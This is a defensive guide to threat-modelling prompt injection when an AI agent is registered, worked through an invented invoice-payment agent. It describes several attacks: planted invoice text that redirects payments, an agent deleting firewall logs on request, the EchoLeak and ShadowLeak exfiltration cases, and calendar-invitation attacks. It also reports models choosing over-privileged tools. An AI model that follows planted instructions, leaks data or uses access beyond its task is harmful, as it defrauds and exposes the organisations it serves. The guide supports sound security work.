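# Threat modelling for prompt injection before an AI agent is deployed: what a registration-stage assessment should contain

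## Prompt injection, AI agents and the registration stage

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them as if they came from the people who run it. The term dates from 2022. The attack can do more harm through an AI agent than through a chatbot, because an agent can take actions as well as give bad answers.

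An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads a mailbox, queries a database or sends a payment. Companies connect agents to their mail, files and accounts, and an attacker who steers such an agent acts with whatever access the company gave it. How much harm an attacker can do therefore depends heavily on decisions the company makes before the agent goes live.

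### The agent loop

Suppose a company uses an agent to answer suppliers' questions, and a supplier writes to ask about a late payment. The software around the model assembles an input from the company's standing instructions, the goal, a description of each tool, and the supplier's message. The model reads this input and produces text. If the text is a tool call, such as a request to look up an invoice number in the accounts database, the software runs the call with the agent's credentials and adds the result to the input. The model then reads the longer input and responds again, and this repeats until the model produces a final answer or the software reaches a limit on the number of steps.

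The model does not access the database directly. It produces text, and ordinary software turns that text into action. But every result comes back into the same input that holds the company's instructions, so a sentence that enters at the second step can affect every later step. The main official text on the subject is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other national cyber agencies, from the United States (two), Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and published in May 2026. It likewise warns that feeding data from tools and the agent's memory into the model's input greatly increases the opportunities for attack, and that a tool can send more or less arbitrary instructions back to the model.

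### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the agent. One of the six agencies' scenarios is an example, although they classify it under the agent's behaviour. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. An insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and, in the same request, to delete the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

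An attacker can carry out indirect prompt injection without access to the agent, by placing instructions in content that the agent reads in the course of its work. For example, suppose an agent reads incoming invoices and prepares payments. An attacker emails an invoice and includes a request, meant for the model, to replace the supplier's bank account with another one. If the model treats the request as part of its task, its next tool call changes the account and the next payment goes to the attacker, even though nobody inside the company has typed anything unusual.

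The difference matters for an assessment because it determines who the possible attackers are. A company can usually list the people who may type to an internal agent, and can discipline them, but anyone with email can write to its accounts address.

### Why some risk remains

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article warns against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack. Many security specialists make that comparison and expect a similar fix.

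Programs use SQL to give commands to most databases. Careless developers build a command by pasting a visitor's web form input directly into its text. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then make the database run it, and may read or alter everything in the database. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer sends the command with gaps in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database can store that text or compare it with other values but can never run it, whatever the visitor writes. This fix spread slowly. By David C's account, the attacks peaked around 2010, when a great many websites already used SQL, and it took a decade of breaches to bring in better defaults.

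A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next, so the company's instructions and the stranger's invoice are both just tokens in that sequence. Researchers have tried to detect injection attempts, to train models to rank instructions above anything in the data that resembles an instruction, and to mark for the model which part is data. David C argues that all of these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

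David C writes that marking the data can make an attack harder. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reported him as arguing that such measures are doomed to failure, but the phrase is the magazine's. He is scornful of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can rephrase without end, and of products whose sellers claim to "stop" prompt injection.

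The fact that a model predicts tokens does not prove that training could never make it ignore planted instructions almost all the time. David C mostly hedges accordingly, writing that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate the attack, though in one place he writes that the risk cannot be mitigated. The argument is much stronger as a basis for planning. A parameterised query works against every input, whereas a model trained to ignore planted instructions will sometimes fail, and an attacker can choose the input and try again. Even a low failure rate may be too high for an agent that moves money, and the record of published defences under attack gives little reason to assume the rate will be low.

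### The confused deputy

David C proposes treating prompt injection as a case of an old problem, the confused deputy, rather than as a kind of code injection. In a confused deputy attack, someone who lacks a privilege tricks a component that has it into using it on their behalf.

For example, a reporting service can write to any file on a server, while an employee who uses it can write to only one folder. The employee asks the service for a report and names the payroll file, which is outside that folder, as the place to save it. The service overwrites the payroll file because it has permission to write there and doesn't check on whose behalf it is acting. A simple fix is for the service to check the employee's permissions as well as its own before it writes.

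David C accepts that developers can repair a classical confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". The example shows why the usual repair does not work for a language model. The reporting service can identify which employee sent the request. But an agent's tool call comes from a model that has processed the company's instructions and a stranger's email together, and nothing in the call reliably shows which of the two produced it.

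He advises the assessor to treat direct use of the agent's tools by an attacker as the worst case. Protection should come mainly from deterministic safeguards, which are ordinary program rules that limit what the agent can do regardless of the model's output, and less from trying to keep bad text away from the model. He also endorses a rule, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, that a model's privileges should drop to a party's level while it processes that party's text. Applied strictly, the rule prevents one agent from both reading strangers' invoices and paying them, which may be the job the company wanted it for. He writes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model, so an assessment that follows his advice must include refusal as a possible outcome.

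The NCSC addressed agents several more times in 2026 and did not withdraw any of this. Its short summary of the six-agency guidance, which New Business reprinted, lists prompt injection among the known weaknesses that agents inherit from language models. In August, after several incidents in which AI models took unsanctioned actions, the Centre issued interim advice that put its December argument in a more practical form. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the Centre told organisations not to rely solely on safeguards inside the model or the agent framework, because attackers or agents may get round them. The Centre was then still working on formal guidance to replace the interim advice, so anyone citing its position should check for the newer text first.

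The joint guidance differs in emphasis. The six agencies recommend prompt-injection filters and want agents to judge how trustworthy a data source is, though the same confusable model has to make that judgement. But they claim only that input controls can "partially mitigate" the common risks, which David C would probably not dispute.

### The registration stage

Many organisations keep an inventory of their software and accounts, and an agent register extends this practice to AI agents. The registration stage is when an organisation enters an agent in that register and gives it an owner, an identity and permissions, before live use. The six agencies treat such a register as a security control in itself and would refuse access to any agent not listed in it.

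The best reason to assess prompt injection at registration is that permissions are still easy to change. Before launch, removing one means editing a request. Six months later, staff and perhaps other agents rely on it, so anyone who wants to remove it will face objections. Organisations tend to grant overly broad permissions at first. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the examples of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings, when it needs only those of the user who asked, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Unlike most other measures, narrow permissions still hold after an attacker has fooled the model.

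Requiring every agent to be registered also means that the same people ask the same questions about each one, whether a department bought it, built it or switched it on inside a product it already pays for. For a bought agent, this may be the first time the organisation's own security staff have any say, since the vendor settled the design long before. Registration covers only the agents that somebody submits, so it is important to refuse access to unregistered ones.

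Registration also gives the agent an owner. Some risk will remain, and a specific person has to accept it before an incident, rather than leaving it to a committee afterwards. The NCSC wants organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* also reports.

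The assessment should focus mostly on what the agent could do with its permissions, which is already on record at registration. The objection that registration is too early for an assessment is fair, but it applies mostly to estimates of how the model will behave, since nobody has yet seen the agent work on real data. The six agencies concede that unpredictable behaviour makes it difficult to assess the risks fully before deployment, so they recommend a phased launch in which access and autonomy grow with experience.

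### Threat modelling in four questions

A threat model is a structured account of what an organisation is protecting, what could go wrong, how the organisation will respond, and whether that response is enough. Adam Shostack, a security engineer who wrote a standard textbook on threat modelling, reduces the practice to four questions. Each question corresponds to a part of the assessment.

| Shostack's question | What the assessor does at registration |
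|---|---|
| What are we working on? | Lists the agent's assets, tools and permissions, and its entry points: the places from which text that an attacker could have written reaches the model |
| What can go wrong? | Traces and ranks the injection paths. Each path runs from one entry point, through the model, to one consequential action, meaning a tool call that changes something, spends something or sends information out |
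| What are we going to do about it? | Chooses the controls that the agent must have before approval |
| Did we do a good job? | Tests the agent, records who accepts or refuses the remaining risk, and names the changes that will reopen the assessment |

The first question, which the NCSC suggests asking, is whether the process needs AI at all, or whether the organisation could simplify it, drop it or automate it more safely. The answer can end the assessment early. The six agencies go further and advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent that can pay suppliers is hard to reconcile with that advice, so its owner should explain in the assessment why the organisation is going ahead.

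Prompt injection changes what counts as a good answer to the fourth question. A website reviewer can rule out SQL injection by checking that every database query is parameterised. For an agent, the best available answer is that the remaining potential harm is small enough for a named person to accept.

### What the six agencies ask for

The agencies put threat modelling in the part of their guidance on deployment, which they address mainly to vendors and operators. They recommend realistic modelling with up-to-date catalogues of threats to agents, and name two sources: the GenAI Security Project of OWASP (the Open Web Application Security Project, a body that publishes widely used lists of software risks) and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The other items on their list are

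- controls that address the agent's capabilities as these develop;
- consistency with the organisation's existing security frameworks, including zero trust, under which no request earns trust merely from where it comes from;
- incident procedures, tested in advance, to detect a compromised agent, contain it and recover;
- regular outside reviews of privileged architectures, with risk models updated as attackers change their methods.

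In an appendix, the agencies make threat modelling a prerequisite for introducing agents, with the results used to tailor mitigations to the environment. Elsewhere, they advise evaluators to base their test scenarios on the threat model.

OWASP ranks prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications. The six agencies do not rank it, but describe it as one way to attack an agent, among risks that they group under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. They tell operators to model threats but do not prescribe a method. They also acknowledge that existing catalogues concentrate on the weaknesses of language models and may miss attacks specific to agents, so an assessor who only checks catalogue entries can overlook an attack path unique to one company's agent. The NCSC's August advice is more specific about where to look: the agent's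 prompts, tools and networks, and the services it can reach. An organisation can list all of these before the agent first runs.

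## Listing the agent's assets, tools and permissions

An invented company's finance department wants to register an agent for supplier invoices. The agent handles 4,000 messages a month from a shared mailbox. It has seven tools, which let it read the mailbox, open attachments, fetch web pages, query the supplier database, update supplier records, send email and queue payments. The payment system releases queued payments of up to £2,000 without human approval and holds larger ones until a clerk approves them. The agent also keeps notes between runs, for example that a certain supplier sends every invoice twice.

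A department might submit an accurate description much like this one, from which an assessor could not tell which account the agent uses to change a supplier's bank details, or whether the agent can email any address. The answer to Shostack's question "What are we working on?" needs that level of detail.

### Assets

Microsoft advises teams to start with assets, meaning whatever they want to protect, before considering attacks (*Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, 2026). For each asset, the assessor records where it is, which tools can reach it, what would happen if an outsider read, changed or deleted it, and who in the company can judge its value.

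| Asset | What the invoice agent can reach | Harm to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Invoices, contracts and letters in the mailbox; suppliers' contact and bank details | An outsider learns prices or bank details |
| Money | The payments account | The company pays an attacker |
| Credentials | Logins for the mailbox and database; the payment system's key | An outsider uses these systems directly, without the agent |
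| Records whose accuracy matters | Suppliers' bank details; which invoices the company has paid | Staff pay the wrong account, or pay twice |
| Saved notes | Whatever the agent wrote in earlier runs | A false note misleads every later run |
| Logs | The history of tool calls and payments | Nobody can reconstruct an incident |
| Reputation | The company's name and email address | Suppliers receive fraudulent mail from a genuine address |

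Changes to the suppliers' bank details could cause losses above the agent's £2,000 limit. The limit applies to payments the agent queues, but clerks pay suppliers from the same records. If the agent changes an account number, the next £80,000 payment a clerk approves may go to the wrong account.

Microsoft argues that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, and that failures there do the most lasting damage. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible for the invoice agent. The company can write off one bad payment, but if it learns that an unknown number of supplier records are wrong, somebody has to check them all.

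Microsoft also counts the integrity of the agent's instructions as an asset. Anyone who can edit the file that holds the invoice agent's standing instructions can redirect the agent without prompt injection, so the assessor should list that file and the people who can change it.

Microsoft also wants teams to ask early what the system should never do. The finance director might answer that the invoice agent must never pay a bank account that no person has checked, and must never send one supplier's bank details to another. Later tests can check for violations of these specific rules. The team can also check the request itself against them, since the seven requested tools would allow the agent to break both.

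### What to record about each tool

Microsoft tells teams to model the system "as it truly operates" rather than the simplified version in the design documents. This includes finding out which actions a person has to approve and what enforces that requirement. In a design document, "Payments over £2,000 need approval" could describe either a check in the payment system, which holds the payment whatever the model outputs, or a sentence in the agent's instructions, which planted text may override.

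For each tool, the assessor should record

- who supplies it and which exact version the agent will run;
- what it reads (how far to trust what it returns is a separate question, about entry points);
- what it changes;
- where it can send data, including to the tool supplier's own servers;
- the limits on its arguments, which are the values that the model fills in, such as an amount or a recipient, counting only limits that a program enforces;
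- whether staff can reverse what it does, and for how long;
- whose credentials it uses.

Tools reach an agent by different routes, so some are easy to overlook. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for checking an agent's tool calls against rules, distinguishes native tools, skills and MCP servers. Native tools come with the agent framework and typically read files, write files and run commands. Skills are reusable packages of instructions and scripts. MCP servers are programs that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools supplied by others. An assessor who asks only for the list of MCP servers will miss the native file and command tools.

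Knowing what a tool changes has become more important as agents do more than look things up. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find agents that staff run without approval, cites an analysis of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, the share of usage involving tools that change something rose from 27% to 65%.

The invoice agent's table, as the assessor might first fill it in, looks like this.

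| Tool | Supplier and version | Reads | Changes | Can send data to | Limits on arguments | Reversible? | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read mailbox | Mail provider, 3.2 | All mail in the shared mailbox, old and new | Marks mail as read | Nowhere | None | Yes | Agent's own identity |
| Open attachments | Open-source MCP server, 0.9 | Any attachment | Temporary files | Unknown; the description promises local processing | File size | Yes, for the files | Local account on the agent's server |
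| Fetch web pages | Agent framework, 5.1 | Any public page | Nothing in the company | Any web server, through the address | None | No | None |
| Query supplier database | In-house, 1.4 | All supplier records, with bank details | Nothing | Nowhere | Fixed queries only | Not applicable | Shared finance service account |
| Update supplier records | In-house, 1.4 | The record it edits | Any field, including bank details | Nowhere | One record per call | Yes, but not payments made meanwhile | Shared finance service account |
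| Send email | Mail provider, 3.2 | Files it attaches | Sent folder | Any address | Message size | No | Agent's own identity |
| Queue payments | Payment provider, 2.0 | Payment status | Payment queue | The payee, through the reference text | £2,000 per payment without a human; no daily total | Only before release | Key in the finance manager's name |

An "unknown" in the table is useful because somebody must resolve it before approval. "None" under limits means the model, and so perhaps an attacker, can set any value. If the company uses a hosted model, everything the tools return also goes to the model's provider. The assessor should record this once for the whole agent.

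The saved notes have no row because the framework reads and writes them without a tool call, but they still need the same fields. In particular, the assessor should find out whether one supplier's messages can lead to notes that the agent later reads while handling another supplier's invoice.

The table can include more detail than this one does. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026), on security mistakes by developers of MCP tools, lists what a reviewer of a third-party server needs to see, including high-risk parameters, approval steps and whether a tool acts as a source or a destination of data. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes an agent that investigates intrusions, lists each tool's interface with the exact cloud permissions it requires. Each tool also runs under its own role, so if someone induces the agent to make an unintended call, the call cannot use a permission that the tool lacks.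 The invoice agent's two database tools share an account, so they do not have this protection.

### Delegated permissions and service accounts

Software can act with the permissions of a signed-in user or with its own. Microsoft calls these delegated permissions and application permissions. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* defines effective permissions as those the software really has when it makes a request. Under delegation, they are the overlap between what the organisation granted the application and what the user may do. If G is the set of permissions granted to the application and U is the set the user holds, the effective set E is

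E = G ∩ U.

An application that runs under its own identity has no user to narrow its access, so E = G.

Suppose the invoice agent worked on behalf of whichever employee opened it. An administrator has granted it permission to read supplier records, update them and queue payments. A junior clerk may read and update supplier records and view the holiday roster. When that clerk opens the agent, it can read and update supplier records. It cannot queue payments, because the clerk isn't allowed to, and it cannot view the roster, because nobody gave the agent that permission. When the finance director opens the same agent, it can queue payments too.

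Delegation keeps users from doing more through an application than they could do themselves. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* gives the example of an application with permission to update every profile in an organisation, and explains that a user doesn't gain the right to update other people's profiles just by running it. Delegation is less useful against planted text, which takes effect with the rights of whoever is using the agent. The assessor should therefore work out E for the most privileged person who will use the agent.

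The invoice agent runs at night, when no clerk is signed in, so it cannot rely on delegation. Microsoft considers a separate identity for the agent ideal for work that needs no user, such as scheduled tasks. Reusing a service account, a software account that several programs may share, takes less effort. The invoice agent reuses the finance service account, which also runs a year-end script that deletes inactive suppliers. The agent's database login can therefore delete suppliers, although nobody wanted it to.

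The update tool has no delete function, but the tool's limits hold only if its code is correct and nobody obtains the login by another route. The assessor should record them separately from the account's limits, which hold even when those conditions fail.

A worse shortcut is to give the agent a person's credentials. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), which the identity-standards body sent to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls this the most pressing threat to agent systems. The Foundation's members report private equity firms whose assistants log in to email as a partner, and insurers whose agents decide claims while logged in as a human adjuster. This evidence is anecdotal, but sharing credentials plainly makes actions harder to attribute. If the invoice agent queues a fraudulent payment with the finance manager's key, the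 log will name the finance manager, and an investigator may be unable to tell which of them did it.

The table should also list when each credential expires. Members of the OpenID Foundation saw a production system whose tokens, or temporary digital passes, stayed valid for four months. The foundation wants most agents' tokens to expire within minutes.

To work out the effective permissions for each tool, the assessor can proceed as follows.

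1. Find the credential that the software attaches to the tool's calls, using the configuration and not the design.
2. List everything that this identity may do, including rights from groups and roles.
3. If the call runs on behalf of a user, keep only what that user may also do.
4. Remove whatever the receiving system itself refuses, such as an unapproved payment over £2,000. Do not remove anything because the agent's instructions forbid it.
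5. Use the credential in a test environment to try an action that should succeed and one that should fail.

The second step takes longer than it sounds because an agent can receive authority in several ways. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026), on the agent accounts in Microsoft's identity system, lists group memberships, directory roles, delegated grants and application grants. Microsoft blocks agents from holding certain high-risk permissions, but otherwise they can request the same kinds as other applications. Compass Security also notes that agents created from one template, called a blueprint, depend on the blueprint's credentials. Someone who steals those credentials may affect every agent made from it, so the assessor should record the blueprint as well as the agent.

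The third step may have no agreed answer when an agent serves several people at once. The OpenID Foundation describes an agent in a chat channel with twelve members, each with different permissions. The agent could have only the permissions that all twelve share, or every permission that any of them has, and current frameworks offer no way to express the choice. For a registration assessment, it is safer to assume the larger set until someone shows that the software enforces the smaller one.

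### Configuration and observed calls

The assessor should take the list of assets, tools and permissions from the running system and then ask staff to explain it. In interviews, staff mostly describe what they intended the agent to do. They can explain why a permission exists and which supplier records matter, but they may not know that a tool's latest version added a function or that a colleague connected another server during a trial.

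Tool descriptions are also unreliable. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare each tool's description with its code. They found mismatches in 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.93%), and at least one mismatch in 35% of the 2,214 servers. On 400 real tools they had also checked by hand, 96% of the mismatches the model reported were genuine, and it found 97% of those that existed.

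The headline figure overstates the danger somewhat, because the most common fault was a description that exaggerated what the tool could do. Undeclared side effects were the main fault in about a quarter of the cases. But some individual cases would be serious in a finance department. One tool was described as running database queries "safely", but it ran any command it received and saved the changes. Another was supposed to get the user's approval before submitting an order to an exchange, but it submitted orders without requesting approval. A converter for "local" PDF files uploaded each file to an outside service. If the invoice agent's attachment tool did the same, it would send every invoice outside the company, and an assessor who relied on its description would wrongly record that the invoices stayed inside.

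Configuration files show which servers the agent will connect to. *Detecting Shadow AI* gives the usual locations of these files for several popular agent programs, mostly in the user's profile folder. Many programs also read a configuration file stored with an individual project. The detector the study evaluated does not scan these project files, so it misses any server declared only there. The assessor should search both the usual locations and the project folders, on the machine where the agent will run and under the account it will use.

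The model's input includes a description of each tool, so a copy of the complete input from one trial run shows every tool the software offered the model in that run. If the input describes more tools than the table lists, the table is incomplete.

The assessor has to watch the agent work to find the rest. *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security study of MCP servers reachable from the internet, argues that registry entries and source code cannot show which access rules a server enforces when it runs, or how a particular organisation has configured it. There is no live data at registration, but the company can run the invoice agent on a test mailbox with invented suppliers. It should record the tool calls, the network connections and the programs that start on the server, then compare these records with the table.

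The table must include everything the company granted, whether or not anyone expects the agent to use it. A trial shows only what the agent happened to do, and the agent may later use a permission that it didn't use in the trial. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models a choice of tools in tasks where a less privileged tool was enough. Six chose a more privileged tool than they needed over 30% of the time. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2. Many agents moved to more powerful tools after a failure. This happened without an attacker, who would have every reason to pick the most powerful tool available.

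### Bills of materials for agents

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a program, with their versions. Organisations use it to check, for example, whether they run a library with a newly discovered flaw. Several groups now want to extend these lists to agents, which would save an assessor some of the work above.

OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* proposes such a list. It covers models, tools, memory, knowledge sources, MCP servers and other agents, and gives each tool's name, description, scheme and endpoint. These fields identify a tool but leave out most of what the invoice agent's table records, such as whether the tool's actions can be reversed and whose credentials it uses. OWASP builds on existing formats for software bills of materials, and its mapping to one of them, CycloneDX, is still a working draft.

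*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a similar list that also covers the system prompt, the starting contents of memory and the scope of each tool's permissions. The paper would identify the model by a fingerprint of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Customers of closed models cannot compute that fingerprint, so they would need a certificate from the provider.

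Some programs generate the list from an agent's source code. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares a generator of the same name with three existing ones on 100 open-source agent programs. One existing generator produced 3,615 entries, mostly models and software packages, but no agents or tools. Another found 971 components, including agents and tools, but did not record which agent could call which tool. AgentFlow completed 98 of the 100 programs and found 2,295 components with 1,008 links between them. The comparison favours AgentFlow because the researchers designed it around the links that their generator looks for, but an assessor does need those links to tell, for example, which of three agents can use a payment tool.

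AgentFlow also misses some risks. The researchers examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not reported as risky, and found a risk in nine. The main causes were custom code around commands, and tools that are attached only while the agent runs. AgentFlow reads Python code written with any of five frameworks, so it cannot help with a bought product whose code the buyer never sees. The buyer has to ask the vendor for the list instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026), a policy memo from an American think tank, proposes ways for policymakers to encourage vendors to disclose the models, datasets, software and services in their products. Until vendors do so routinely, a buyer can make the list a condition of registration.

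### Common omissions

The tool for fetching web pages is the easiest to misclassify, because it can send data out even though it appears only to bring information in. The model writes the address of the page it wants, and the request delivers that address to whoever runs the web server. If the address contains a supplier's account number, the number has left the company before any page comes back. In the table, this error appears as a tool that accepts a free-form address but has "nowhere" under "can send data to". In a trial, it appears in the network log as requests to servers that nobody listed, or as addresses much longer than the task requires.

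Automatic image loading can send data out even if the agent has no web-fetching tool. Suppose the invoice agent emails the clerks a daily summary, and their mail program loads images when they open it. If the summary contains a link to an image on an outside server, the clerk's computer requests the image and sends the server whatever text the link contains. The agent's log shows only an ordinary summary, but the company's web traffic shows a request from the clerk's machine just after the clerk opens the message. The assessor can check for this by putting a link to an image on the company's own server in a test summary and watching for the request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn more generally that tools may act outside the part of the system that the organisation monitors, and may leak data unnoticed.

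A tool that runs code can do more than its listed purpose suggests. For example, an attachment tool might run a short script to read unusual spreadsheets. Unless something confines it, that script can open any file the server's account can open, connect to any address the server can reach, and use any password it can find. A row marked only "opens attachments" leaves all of this out. The MCP specification, as quoted in *Detecting Shadow AI*, warns that tools "represent arbitrary code execution", and a local server runs with the permissions of the user's account. The assessor can spot the omission in the list of running programs, where a command shell or a browser appears beneath the agent. The assessor should record separately which commands the tool can run, which files it can open and which outside addresses it can reach. Zhao and colleagues divide their rules for tool calls in the same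 way.

An agent can hand part of its work to a sub-agent that has tools the agent itself lacks. Wang and colleagues give the example of a research agent whose only tool is web search, but which can pass its task to an operations agent that can send email. The two share a stored memory. A list of the research agent's own tools would wrongly suggest that it cannot cause an email to be sent. The six agencies add that operators cannot always see when an agent creates a sub-agent or passes on a task. An assessor can detect that a tool is missing from the list when the tool's log contains calls made during the agent's run but not by the agent itself. The assessor should follow each handoff and add the receiving agent's tools to the table.

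Inherited roles are recorded only in the identity system. The six agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation reviews the agent's permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits its privileges, and can modify contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. In the invoice example, an administrator might add the agent to the "Finance Operations" group because that is the quickest way to give it access to the shared mailbox. If the group can also read the payroll folder, so can the agent, but the request form would list only the mailbox. The assessor can find the omission by comparing the permissions granted directly to the agent with everything its identity can open, or by logging in with the agent's credential and trying the payroll folder.

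## Finding where an attacker's text can enter

The invoice agent's tool table lists what each tool reads. For the mail tool, it lists "all mail in the shared mailbox", but not who wrote it. To finish answering Shostack's first question, the assessor has to find the agent's entry points, the places where an attacker's text could reach the model.

The assessor can start with the copy of the model's complete input from a trial run, already used to check the list of tools, and note the source of each passage, such as the standing instructions, a tool description, an email, a database field or a note from an earlier run. For every source, the assessor records who can write there, how hard it would be for an outsider to do so, and whether a person would see the text before the agent does. One trial will not draw on every source, so the assessor should add any that appear only in the tool table.

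### Trust labels

How far to trust a piece of text depends much more on who can write to its source than on where that source is, although people often judge by location. Suppose staff need a password to open a company's database, but suppliers add their own delivery instructions to it through an online form. A stranger who registers as a supplier can then put text into the database, where the invoice agent will read it.

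Three labels are enough for most agents. Text is *controlled* if only the people who maintain the agent can write it, *internal* if other employees can, and *untrusted* if anyone outside the company can. If several groups can write to the same place, text from it takes the label of the least trusted group.

Whatever a person, program or model derives from untrusted text stays untrusted. If L(x) is the label of a text x, and the agent produces a text d from sources s₁ to sₙ, then

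L(d) = min(L(s₁), …, L(sₙ)),

where untrusted is the lowest label and controlled the highest. For example, the invoice agent reads a supplier's email and the company's payment policy, and writes a two-line summary. The summary is untrusted even if it repeats no phrase from the email, because the email may have determined what the summary says. The same goes for a translation, the text that a program extracts from a scanned invoice, and a database field that the agent fills in.

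Once the agent has read one supplier's message, everything the model produces in the rest of that run is untrusted, including its tool calls. A second model's approval does not raise the output's trust level, because that model has read the same text. A person can raise it by checking the content against an independent source, such as by phoning the supplier on a number the company already had. A program can help by accepting only a very narrow format. A field limited to eight digits cannot carry an instruction, but it can carry a fraudster's account number, so the assessor should record injected instructions and false data as separate dangers.

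The invoice agent has five entry points for the content it reads in its daily work.

| Entry point | Location | Who can write there | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | The company's mail server | Anyone who has the accounts address | Untrusted |
| Attachments | The mail server, then a temporary folder | The sender, and whoever made a file that the sender passes on | Untrusted |
| Web pages | Other organisations' servers | The site's owner, contributors and commenters | Untrusted |
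| Free-text fields in supplier records | The company's own database | Suppliers, through the online form; clerks; the agent | Untrusted |
| Saved notes | The agent's server | The agent, from anything it has read | Untrusted |

All five have the same label, but a department that labelled by location would probably have called the last two internal. It might also want to treat mail from colleagues as internal, but that works only if the mail system verifies the sender and the message contains nothing from outside. A clerk who forwards a supplier's invoice, for example, sends the agent the supplier's text under a colleague's name. It is simpler to label the whole mailbox untrusted.

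The input also contains the descriptions of the agent's seven tools, one of which comes from an open-source server that outsiders maintain. The assessor has to label these descriptions too, and any skills and configuration files.

### Kinds of entry point

Other agents read other things. The table compares the main kinds of entry point by how easily an outsider can use them.

| Kind | Who can write there | Cost to an attacker | Does a person see the text first? |
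|---|---|---|---|
| Email and attachments | Anyone with the address | Almost nothing | Only if someone reads the mailbox before the agent does |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone with the address, unless a setting restricts it | Almost nothing | Perhaps, if the user looks at the calendar |
| Issues in a public code repository | Anyone with a free account | A few minutes | Not if the agent runs on every new issue |
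| Web pages | Owners, contributors, commenters | Nothing for a comment; a small sum for a website | Rarely |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever maintains the tool's server | Building a server and getting someone to connect it | Perhaps once, at installation |
| Skills and configuration files | Whoever publishes the skill or can change the project | A skill that someone installs, or a change that someone accepts | Only if someone reviews them |
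| Saved memory | Anyone whose text the agent has read | One earlier injection that worked | Rarely |
| Messages from other agents | Anyone who can write to what those agents read | The cost of the cheapest of those places | Almost never |

The invoice agent runs at night, so no clerk reads the evening's messages before the agent processes them. Even a clerk who checked first might miss planted text, because a document can contain text that is invisible on screen but still reaches the model.

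### Email and calendar invitations

EchoLeak, the best-known email case, was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail and files. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found it and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*. An outsider emails an employee, who later asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the planted text makes it put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's program loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker. The tool table has to cover this image-loading route. Aim Security's researchers got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions, its filter for outside links, and its restriction on where images could come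 from.

Microsoft fixed the service in May 2025, a month before the flaw became public, and customers did not have to do anything. The fix reportedly included an option to exclude outside mail from Copilot's sources in some contexts, which amounts to acting on a trust label. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, that the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5, and that Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, although only the researchers are known to have used the flaw.

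*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature with access to a Gmail account. An email made the research agent look for sensitive messages and send their contents to an outside address. The attack worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests. The agent sent the data from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring might not have recorded it. An assessor who plans to watch network traffic for leaks should therefore first find out whose network the agent uses.

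A calendar invitation is as easy to send as an email, and people are less likely to think of it as a message from a stranger. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked assistants built on Google's Gemini models through invitations, emails and shared documents. They demonstrated 14 attacks and rated their risks. The attacker needs only the victim's address. The planted text is in the invitation's title, and it reaches the model when the user asks what is on the calendar. In some of the attacks, the assistant deleted appointments, opened the windows of a home or started a video call that showed the user to the attacker.

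Google Calendar lets users choose whether invitations appear from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded. Nassi and colleagues suspect that most people never change this setting. An assessor can check it in a minute, but limiting invitations to known senders does not block those from a former colleague.

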